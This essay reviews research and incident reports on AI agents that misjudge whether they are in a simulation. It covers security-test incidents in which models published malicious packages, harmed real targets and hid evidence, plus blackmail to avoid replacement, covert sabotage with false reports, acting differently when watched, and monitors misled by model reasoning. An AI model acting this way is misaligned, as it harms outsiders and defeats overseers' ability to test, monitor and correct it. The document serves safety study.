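peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found the first effect. The experiment put one sentence at the start of an obvious trap for cheats, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 then took the forbidden shortcut in 7 percent of runs instead of 34 percent, while the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the chart covers a single environment. If the result holds more widely, good behavior in a test says less about what Fable 5.2 does when nothing suggests that anyone is measuring. METR (2026) raised a related concern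 about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned a good deal about the test environment. If later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, METR wrote, it might become more worried, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

Suspicion of a simulation is more dangerous when the agent is the last line of defense. In the earlier example, acting without safeguards has an expected loss of $2,000, while pausing costs $100. An agent that is 95 percent sure it is in a simulation would calculate an expected loss of only $100, equal to the cost of pausing, and if it were any surer it would act. Its estimate of the safeguards could be perfectly accurate and still not affect its choice. Almost any odd detail can support the suspicion, since real computer systems contain plenty of leftover test accounts, strange names and half-finished files.

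OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that they were being monitored, as 凤凰网科技 also reports. Telling agents about a monitor might make them more careful, but it also leaves the monitor less reasoning to read. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's accompanying technical report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

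### Whether models judge real people and real stakes correctly

The best direct evidence comes from another AISI study. During one of AISI's security tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 targeted the real maintainer of a public software project and described them as a simulated part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation without internet access and asked several models whether the maintainer was real.

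They identified 15 types of argument in the answers that they judged clearly invalid, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In the most common, which appeared in 90 percent of responses, Mythos 5 took the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a planted character. But many human programmers use such assistants, so the file is about equally likely whether the maintainer is real or simulated, and it should have left the credence unchanged. Other answers cited the maintainer's invitation to contribute, or the date of 2026, which was the actual year. A few treated agreement between independent sources as a sign of a good simulation, although such agreement is evidence against a simulation.

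Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion that lets the task continue influences how the model reads the evidence. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it worked, though it had learned nothing that supported the change. The researchers lacked details of the model's training, so their explanation of where the tendency comes from is a hypothesis. Most of the models often continued the attack even in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm a real person.

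In a second experiment, models made the opposite mistake. Eight models worked through 100 security exercises in which everything was simulated, including well-known websites. All but GPT-6 Astra said more often that the sites were real than that they were simulated. In one run, Mythos 5 argued from a site's security certificate that the site must be genuine. In another, it decided that the certificate was part of the simulation. Mistaking a simulation for reality usually does less harm than the reverse.

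GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24 percent, and the others in less than 10 percent. These rates may reflect real skill, but every exercise was a simulation, so a model that always suspected one would also have scored perfectly. To measure skill, researchers also need to know how often a model wrongly suspects a simulation during real work. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI has reported a rate of 0.76 percent in its own internal use.

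Even a rate that low matters, because real tasks vastly outnumber tests. Suppose, with invented figures for everything except OpenAI's rate, that tests make up 1 percent of a model's runs and that it recognizes 90 percent of them. In 100,000 runs, it would correctly identify 900 tests and mistake about 750 real tasks for simulations. Roughly 46 percent of the runs it judged to be simulations would therefore involve real systems.

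## What models did when they were wrongly told they were in an isolated simulation

An agent may also mistake a real system for a simulation because its operator told it so. In several security exercises in 2026, Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. These cases are the clearest documented test of a false assurance because the statement was explicit, it concerned one particular safeguard (isolation), and Anthropic has detailed records of what its models did as evidence against the statement accumulated.

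The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice computer system and find a hidden piece of data, the "flag". An outside company, Irregular, built them. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. The models ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because the exercises were supposed to measure what the models could do. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the setup of the environment. Once that layer failed, little except the model's own judgment protected any outside organization it reached.

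### The four incidents

Anthropic began looking for these incidents after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment. In 141,006 runs where a model might have reached the internet, Anthropic found three incidents covering six runs. That search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any, and found nothing else as severe. Each of the seven runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

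In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. After failing for most of the session, it searched for anything else belonging to the company and found a real business with almost the same name. It downloaded the business's user records and deleted an account. The model knew the website was real and wrote this in its reasoning. The same thing happened in three other runs. In two of the four runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the challenge. The fact that the company was real did not make the model stop in any of the four runs.

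The second incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Early on, it noted that the site's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet." It wrote that, if so, publishing there would be a real attack and not acceptable. But it then concluded that the site was simulated, partly because it didn't recognize the site's security certificates, which were genuine, and partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which was correct. When 15 outside systems installed the package, it assumed they were scripted actors in the exercise. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but Mythos 5 was preparing another when its session timed out.

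An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, was the only one to stop because it recognized a real target. Its assigned target had shut down automatically partway through the exercise. The model then tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet. It attacked neighboring computers, which it took for other contestants' targets, and got into one organization's systems. Hundreds of actions later, it saw the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and ended the attack.

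The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable, recognized that the task was impossible and tried to end the exercise. The command for giving up didn't work, again because of a misconfiguration, and the model tried it seven more times. It eventually got into an outside organization's computer and read one person's private information, and it continued until it had used up its text budget. The model assumed that the computer belonged to the exercise, though it never called its surroundings a simulation. Only 1 percent of its reasoning passages considered that the computer might not be part of the exercise. Anthropic has analyzed this case less thoroughly than the others and is less worried by it, mainly because the model tried to quit.

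### From an operational failure to a failure of the models

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs the model). The models had been asked to attack something and had been given false information about where they were, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat what they found as part of the exercise. Such exercises normally include realistic details, so a convincing website was only weak evidence that the target was real. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, its newest, had stopped on its own. But it already thought Mythos 5 had gone too far, whatever the model believed.

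By the end of August, Anthropic was blaming both its own security and the models' reasoning. The full assessment in September found that the models had shown biased reasoning, reading evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even if it might do harm. Anthropic's view changed after it replayed parts of the transcripts, with and without edits, and questioned the models along the way. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

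Anthropic showed each result that Mythos 5 had received to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly read the evidence that way in only 1 percent of its actions. This comparison exaggerates the bias, because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each result was real, and because a model that has been told it has no internet access has some reason to read a realistic page as a good imitation. The comparison is fairer for the research model, which was already considering whether the evidence was real. It read 31 percent of the evidence as real, while separate copies read 66 percent that way.

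The result of a second test is harder to explain as an honest mistake. Anthropic replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package and added evidence that the internet was real. In about 88 percent of replays, the model then said that the target might be real, up from about 11 percent without the evidence. But it went ahead in about 45 percent of replays with or without the evidence. If a false belief had been driving its behavior, the evidence should have made it go ahead less often.

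Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, and in 13 percent otherwise. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing after it had admitted some chance of real harm, it withdrew the admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7 percent of the time. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent when asked why it was going ahead despite that chance.

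Even with those estimates, Mythos 5 should have stopped. Publishing a malicious package on the real PyPI is almost certain to cause harm, so with the $100,000 loss and $100 pause from the earlier worked example, a 5 percent chance that the site was real would mean an expected loss of about $5,000. At 1 percent, it would still be about $1,000, ten times the cost of pausing. Mythos 5's remaining doubt was therefore enough reason to pause, even if it couldn't work out whether it was in a simulation.

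The research model's decision to stop was weaker evidence than it had seemed in July. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from the point where the model had recognized the company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in each set of ten actions, it would stop within a hundred actions about 43 percent of the time. But if whatever kept it going through one set also kept it going through the next, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

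Anthropic also used tools meant to read a model's internal states. The results gave some hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down, but Anthropic considers them inconclusive on their own.

The two explanations are compatible, since a misconfiguration left the environments without isolation and the models' own faults kept them from making up for it. Anthropic still believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But it is judging its own models, and says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

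An outside opinion would therefore be valuable. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's employees, for an initial eight weeks that METR and Anthropic can extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is separate work based only on a risk report from August.

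### The British case

The UK AI Security Institute's incident, also in July, looks similar, but its agents were not falsely told they were isolated. AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. The incident is still relevant because it shows how a model treats evidence that a person it is dealing with is real.

AISI gave seven models a security challenge over a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about one in five of that model's runs. The other was one of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the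 maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic had found no attempt to hide evidence in its own four incidents.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes Mythos 5's reasoning that GitHub, which hosts the project, was probably "genuinely real". The model still concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

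The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the first unsanctioned actions, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. Until then, the main safeguard against the attack on the project was the maintainer, who had never agreed to take part in a test. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

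An error in some prompts partly explains this behavior. It led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. But in some other runs, the agent behaved the same way even though it had all the instructions it needed for the intended solution.

### What the October replay found

To test whether better information would have stopped Mythos 5, Järviniemi and colleagues restarted it from just before it submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise or that the model was on the real internet. Another model simulated the results of Mythos 5's actions so that it could do no damage.

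With about four of the added statements, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. That is a small sample, but if the true rate were below about 89 percent, there would be less than a 5 percent chance of it continuing in all 25.

Adding an explicit instruction not to attack had a much larger effect. Mythos 5 then attacked in 3 of 25 replays. This fits what Anthropic found when it edited its own transcripts. The table shows how often each model went ahead:

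| Model and target | With evidence that the target was real | With a notice or instruction that it was off limits |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, company website | 67% (69% without the evidence) | 23% after a notice on the site, 0% after a note from the operator |
| Mythos 5, PyPI | About 45%, with or without the evidence | 10% if the reminder was the latest message, 60% if it came three turns earlier (100% without a reminder) |
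| Mythos 5, project maintainer | 100%, with or without the evidence | 12% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the replays began at different points and counted different actions. The Opus 4.7 figures, for example, include replays in which the model only read pages. But within every row, a clear limit reduced the counted actions more than evidence about whether the environment was real. The PyPI figures also show how quickly a limit can lose its effect, even while it is still in the context window.

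In one exception, Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that a server was live on the public internet. Mythos 5 then never published the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Equally plain statements had no effect in AISI's replay. This may be because Anthropic's line was in the result the model had just received, whereas AISI's statements were in a long summary of past work, and the model there had already gone further with its plan. If so, a warning needs to appear when the model is about to act.

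Of the other models in the replay, only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The size of the gap between a model's answers and its actions depended on the question it was asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

In the separate set of 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, compared with 8 percent for the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic's later models did so less often, at 1 percent for Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose with newer releases, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. However, GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate may overstate what it would do to a real person.

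The improvement in Anthropic's models may not be entirely real either. The improved models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't separate the effect of that suspicion from the effect of better values. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than it looks, since the model held back mostly because it expected practical obstacles. Opus 5 and the later Claude models mostly gave a better reason, that an attack would be out of scope or harmful.

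Anthropic's own simulations also showed an improvement, but of a different size. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic counted more kinds of harm, including faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke bad behavior. On one of the real transcripts, from the research model, Opus 5 almost always went ahead with the attack.

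### How unusual the conditions were

If each run counts as a separate incident, six incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. Nobody has reported how many of the runs came across a real system, so this figure can't tell us how often models attack the real systems they come across. In AISI's exercise, where the internet was open and the task was very hard, the rate for Mythos 5 was about one in five. The rate in another setting could fall almost anywhere between these two figures, or outside them.

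All of the real cases were also exercises in which the model was told to attack something. An accounting agent that reached a stranger's database would have no such instruction to misapply, so Anthropic thinks the behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic also tested the filters on its public models against the first three incidents and reports that they would have blocked all three.

Some evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond security work. It comes from simulated software and data engineering tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. It is unclear how often agents meet such tasks in real work.

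### Three kinds of failure

Some models failed to notice an important fact. The early version of Opus 4.6 hardly considered that a computer might belong to somebody outside the exercise. Opus 4.7 noticed that the company was real but asked whether it had permission in only 1.5 percent of replays. The remedy for this kind of failure is better information and a specific question at the right time, because a vague question isn't enough. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorized, it said yes 75 percent of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that the authorization did not cover such a system.

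Operators can also state the limits directly as instructions, which still apply if the environment is misconfigured. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." If the connection turns out to be open, the second wording misleads the agent about everything it finds there.

In the second kind of failure, the agent notices the evidence but explains it away, as Mythos 5 did with the sign-up page and the research model did with the certificates. More evidence of the same kind is little help, because the agent can explain it away in the same way. It is better to have the evidence judged by something that isn't trying to finish the task. A fresh copy of the same model may be enough, since the copies that saw each result alone judged it much more accurately.

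However, the judge should not rely on the agent's own account. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. When that reasoning was removed from the transcripts, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

Another remedy is to give the agent less reason to explain the evidence away. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a command for abandoning an impossible task and a promise not to penalize its use. When the model had just discovered that its target was gone, it gave up within four turns every time. Once it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40 percent of the time. The command also has to work, as the early Opus 4.6 case shows.

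In the third kind of failure, the model knows an action is harmful and takes it anyway. The clearest example is Mythos 5 in AISI's replay, though "knows" may be too strong. The model recognized the harm when someone asked about it, but may not have done so without the question. Across models, only 11 to 57 percent of attacks included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Some apparent failures of the third kind may therefore be of the first kind, in which the model doesn't think about the harm while working.

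If an agent knows it isn't in a simulation and goes ahead anyway, better information won't help, and a second opinion will help only if it has the power to stop the agent. Training may reduce the tendency, but in the meantime the operator needs a barrier outside the model. Anthropic tested Claude Code's automated check on the transcripts, and it would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's. Mythos 5 often tried to get around the blocks, though only in simple ways. The check would have blocked just 7 percent of the research model's actions, perhaps because the check's instructions were to allow normal exercise activity. A closed network connection, which Anthropic thought it had, doesn't depend on recognizing which actions are dangerous.

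## Whether caution should depend on being unchecked

A closed network connection would have stopped the models in those exercises regardless of what they believed. Many agents have no such barrier, so much depends on how an agent behaves when it has reason to think nothing else would catch a mistake. There are arguments for taking more care in that position, for behaving the same way whether or not anyone is watching, and for not letting safety rest on the agent's behavior at all.

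### More care when safeguards seem to be missing

Responsive caution, as we can call it, is the policy of taking more care when safeguards seem to be absent. The argument for it has three premises:

1. An agent should take a precaution when the harm it prevents, on average, is worth more than the precaution costs.
2. An action does more harm on average when nothing would catch a mistake.
3. An agent can sometimes tell, at least roughly, whether anything would.

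If all three are true, an agent with evidence that it is unguarded should be more careful than one with evidence that it isn't.

The first two premises are the calculation behind the $100 pause, and anyone who accepts the assurance has already accepted them. An agent that relaxes because other safeguards exist has a reason not to relax when they are absent. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to the people who deploy its models. It has urged them to be cautious about roles with little human oversight and access to sensitive information. OpenAI comes closer to addressing the model itself. It wants an agent to err on the side of caution when the user's goals are unclear and to limit the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause. That rule does not cover doubt about whether other safeguards exist.

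The third premise is the weakest, because responsive caution can only be as good as the agent's estimate of its own situation. Silence is poor evidence for that estimate, and Mythos 5 explained away much better evidence.

### The same conduct, watched or unwatched

An agent that behaves the same way whether or not it is being checked doesn't need that estimate. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks for "behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed." *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) uses this line to assess a Gemini model. Under a related rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the model should treat the effects of its actions as real unless it has explicit instructions to the contrary, even when it is probably in a simulation, in training or in a test. OpenAI reasons that consistency makes the model's behavior reliable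 and lets the company measure its safety properly.

Developers learn how a model will behave in use mainly by testing it beforehand. According to *A framework for eval awareness*, a test should bring out the behavior the model would show in deployment. If the model behaves differently whenever it recognizes a test, the results show only how it behaves in tests. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 5 percent of the runs it believes are real and never in runs it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 90 percent of tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.5 percent, a tenth of the true one. If it recognizes 99 percent, a thousand test runs will more likely than not include no shortcuts at all.

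*Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. The models showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo doubted it could learn much about their alignment without substantial further experiments.

OpenAI's rule addresses only whether an action has real effects. An agent could treat every deletion as real and still delete more freely when it believes backups exist. The rule's exception for explicit instructions leaves another gap. Before the security-test incidents, Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation. This was arguably a description of their surroundings, not an instruction to treat effects as unreal, so a careful model would still have followed the rule, but it would have had to interpret the statement that way.

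Constant conduct also doesn't settle how careful to be. An agent that always deletes at once is perfectly consistent.

### Safety that doesn't rest on the agent

Supporters of outside control point out that the agent's judgment may itself have failed. An agent uses the same judgment to choose an action and to decide how carefully to check it. If it has mistaken a live database for a disposable one, it will probably also conclude that there is little to check. A barrier outside the model isn't exposed to this common-cause failure because it doesn't rely on the agent's judgment.

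Järviniemi and colleagues take this view of test environments, calling alignment only one measure among several. They consider it essential to harden the environment so that a model could not cause harm or leave the intended scope even if it tried. Anthropic supports the same idea in how it wants the model to behave. The first item on its list of what it wants from Claude is that the model not undermine appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development.

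This is sound advice for operators and is compatible with both of the other policies, but it is incomplete as advice to the agent. An agent that is the last line of defense has, by definition, no effective control around it, and it usually can't install one. Outside controls also fail, as Anthropic's supposedly closed network did, so even an operator who has done everything right needs to know what the agent will do when a control turns out to be missing.

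### How behavior varies with what a model believes

The best-known evidence, from 2025, suggests that agents take less care when they believe the stakes are real, which is the opposite of what responsive caution assumes.

In an experiment from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 managed email for a fictional company and learned from the messages that an executive planned to have it replaced and was having an affair. It often threatened to expose the affair. In one version, Anthropic told the model to work out, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. Out of 500 runs, the model classified the situation as real in 107 and resorted to blackmail in 59 of those (55.1 percent). It classified the situation as an evaluation in 324 and resorted to blackmail in 21 of those (6.5 percent). It didn't clearly classify the other 69. A tester who pooled the runs it did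 classify would have reported a blackmail rate of about 19 percent, roughly a third of the rate in the runs it classified as real.

Anthropic warned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what it relies on. The model's own statements also determined which group each run fell into. Whatever led it to call a run real may also have led it to blackmail, so the gap between the groups doesn't prove that the belief caused the behavior.

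Newer Claude models no longer behave this way in that test, and how this was fixed is relevant to behaving the same whether or not anyone is checking. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant resisted temptation, but misbehavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the example answers also reasoned about ethics, it fell to about 3 percent. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did little to improve the model's behavior in broader audits, so this training mostly made the problem harder to detect. Training on conversations in which the model advised a user on the user's own dilemma worked as well with a twenty-eighth as much text, and it did improve results in the broader audit. A low score on a test that resembles the training data therefore doesn't show whether the model's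 behavior has improved in general or only on that kind of test.

*From 8B to Frontier*, a 2026 experiment with 22 models, told models in some runs that a compliance team would review their actions and in others that no human would. GPT-4.1 blackmailed much less often under review, while five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic almost never did in either condition. The near-zero rates are encouraging, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly identified the scenario as a test. A model may also have taken the mention of a compliance team as a hint to follow the rules. But GPT-4.1 blackmailed in only 9 percent of runs with an explicit safety instruction, compared with 71 percent with the compliance team, so any such hint was weak at best.

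In *SayDo* (2026), models controlled simulated robots on hazardous tasks, and those that voiced a suspicion of being tested acted unsafely less often. In one episode, though, a model reasoned that the right answer might be to refuse, but it poured after deciding that "the eval probably wants the pour done."

Lynch and colleagues found no such pattern in Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a simulated AI lab, the model objected to an experiment, lost the argument, and then secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. In one run it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported that everything had gone normally.

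| Model and harmful act | Believed or told it was tested or watched | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, blackmail (Anthropic) | 6.5% | 55.1% |
| GPT-4.1, blackmail (*From 8B to Frontier*) | 71% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, leaking documents (*From 8B to Frontier*) | 65% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, blackmail (*From 8B to Frontier*) | 94% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, unsafe robot actions (*SayDo*) | 24% | 39% |
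| Gemini 3.1 Pro, covert sabotage (Lynch and colleagues) | 7 of 12 runs | 4 of 8 runs |

In every row except the last, the model did more harm when it thought the situation was real or that nobody was watching. The Gemini numbers are too small to show a difference.

In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem note the opposite pattern, that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when real consequences seem absent. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that the model sometimes justified attacking targets outside its task by saying the environment was simulated. But it often attacked while quite unsure of this, and within one run it could call the same target real and later simulated, so the simulation may have been more an excuse than a cause. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behavior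 as evidence even when the model has correctly said that nothing is real, partly because some models also say this in real use.

A model that behaves better in tests may be hiding its usual behavior from observers, but there are other possible explanations. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* proposes that models give researchers the answers they seem to want. In its experiments, models often kept behaving well after being told they were in real use, when a scheming model should have behaved worse.

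All of these experiments measured whether a model would do something forbidden, whereas responsive caution is about how thoroughly an honest agent guards against its own mistakes. A model could improve in one of these without improving in the other.

### The same skill in a worse agent

To take more care when it is alone, an agent has to be good at noticing that it is alone. The main difficulty with responsive caution is that a model that would misbehave when unobserved needs the same skill. Developers who train this skill don't know for certain which kind of model they are training.

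Some invented numbers show how little doubt it takes. In the earlier example, an agent that notices its safeguards are missing pauses and saves $1,900. Suppose that a bad agent which notices the same thing uses the opportunity to cause the full $100,000 loss, which it would otherwise not have risked. If *q* is the probability that the agent is bad, the skill does as much harm as good when

(1 − *q*) × $1,900 = *q* × $100,000

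which gives *q* of about 1.9 percent. A developer who is less than 98 percent sure of the model's intentions should not want it to have the skill, on these figures.

The figures understate the case for responsive caution in one way, because developers can't simply keep models from learning to detect missing safeguards. Recent models already consider, unprompted, whether they are being tested. Developers can still influence how a model acts on that thought. If a bad agent would have noticed its opportunity anyway, training an honest one to respond with more care doesn't make the bad one more likely to notice.

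The objection is also weaker for some kinds of evidence than for others. An agent that wants to hide something needs to know that nobody reviews its actions and no monitor is running. Knowing whether a backup exists does little to help it hide anything, although it would help an agent that wanted to do permanent damage. So a developer could train agents to investigate whether an action can be undone without training them to investigate who is watching. This would preserve much of the benefit, because the harm a mistake can do often depends on whether there is a usable backup.

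Another danger is that even a well-meaning agent may act without permission if it concludes that it is the only thing standing between its operator and a harm. In Lynch and colleagues' simulated lab, several models blocked or altered the experiment without permission, though they told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 runs and Opus 4.7 in 2. In a different scenario, GPT-5.5 found signs of fraud by its user and wrote to investors after the user had told it to stop acting. The researchers had searched for situations that would provoke such behavior, so the rates are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary work. But the cases show why the extra care has to consist of doing less or acting more slowly. OpenAI's rule on scope makes no exception for unapproved actions that seem to be in the user's interest.

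### Caution that can only go up

A natural reply to the worry about hidden misbehavior is that an agent may become more cautious when it sees signs that nobody is checking, but should never become less cautious because somebody seems to be.

An agent that makes ten checks when it believes it is alone and four when it believes it is being watched could be described equally well as more careful when alone or less careful when watched. The one-way rule differs from being less careful when watched only if it sets a normal level of care independently and doesn't let the agent drop below that level because it believes it is being watched.

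Then we have to decide where to set the floor. Suppose it is the level of care that is enough when a reviewer and backups both work, and the agent wrongly believes it has a reviewer. It sees no sign of being alone, so nothing raises its caution. It skips the pause, and the expected loss is $2,000 instead of the $40 it assumed. The one-way rule therefore gives no protection against a false assurance, which is the case where protection is needed most. If the floor is instead the level suited to having no safeguards, a missing reviewer causes no extra damage, but signs that safeguards are missing can't raise caution any further. The rule then amounts to always taking the same high level of care.

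Even with a low floor, the one-way rule has an advantage over unrestricted responsive caution. A tester who watches the agent sees it at its least careful, so a good test result is still evidence that it will behave well unwatched. This holds as long as the agent behaves no worse when unwatched, even if it doesn't behave identically.

It is hard to check that an agent follows the rule when unwatched, because testing it means watching it, and a suspicious model may not believe that it is alone. More realistic tests help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found signs of test awareness in GPT-5.2 roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real traffic. In tests that simulated deployment, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. Testers could compare a model's behavior in the two kinds of test to see whether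 it is less careful when it is less suspicious.

Models don't reliably follow a one-way rule. In *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), experimenters warned a model in charge of a subordinate that they would log everything the subordinate did and hold the model responsible. With the warning, a DeepSeek model delegated harmful work in 6 percent of cases, compared with 65 percent without it, presumably because it was less careful when it would not be held responsible. A GPT model instead refused less often with the warning, and the share of harmful tasks carried out in full rose from 37 to 53 percent. Those percentages fit a set of 49 tasks, which would make the change an increase from 18 tasks to 26, and that could be chance. If the effect is real, it looks like the unwanted side of responsive caution, where an agent becomes less careful because someone is keeping a record.

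### Old customer records on a Sunday night

Suppose a company schedules an agent to run at 2 a.m. on a Sunday and delete the records of customers who have bought nothing for seven years. Its search returns 40,000 records. The agent has permission to delete them and has been told that the company keeps backups. A few thousand have no purchase date, perhaps because they came from an older system. The agent asks about these in the team's channel and gets no answer.

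An agent using responsive caution treats the silence and the hour as evidence that nobody will catch a mistake. It also can't confirm that the backups cover this database, so it marks the records for deletion, leaves them in place and reports the missing dates. If it were a Tuesday afternoon and a database manager had read the list and recently restored a backup, the agent would delete the records at once.

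Under constant conduct, the agent does on Sunday what it would do on Tuesday or in a test copy with invented customers. The principle alone doesn't determine what the agent should do. OpenAI addresses this with a preference for reversible steps. In an example from the *Model Spec*, a user asks for help with a crowded inbox, and the approved reply offers to archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them. An agent that applied the same preference here would mark the records and show somebody the list, regardless of the day.

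Someone who believes in outside control would have restricted the agent's permissions beforehand. If its account can only mark records as deleted, and a separate program erases them 30 days later unless somebody objects, the company has a month to notice that the blank dates were a mistake, so how the agent interpreted them hardly matters. If the operator never set this up, the agent has little guidance on Sunday night, except that it shouldn't widen its own permissions or work around its existing limits.

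An agent following any of these policies could reach the same decision on Sunday, but on Tuesday only the responsive agent deletes the records immediately. That saves time if the manager read the list. If the manager approves nearly everything, as the testers in Anthropic's coding study did, the agent has become less cautious because of a safeguard that doesn't exist.

Leaving the records in place can also do harm, because the company may have promised its customers that it would erase old data, or the law may require it. A delay until Monday will usually do far less damage than permanently losing the records of a few thousand active customers. But an agent that finds the channel silent every Sunday for a year and postpones the deletion each time has disobeyed its instructions while appearing careful.

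### Fixed care for irreversible actions

When a possible loss is large and permanent, even responsive caution hardly changes with the evidence. In the earlier example, the agent had to be about 97 percent sure of its safeguards before it could skip the pause. An agent will seldom be that sure, given what it can usually see.

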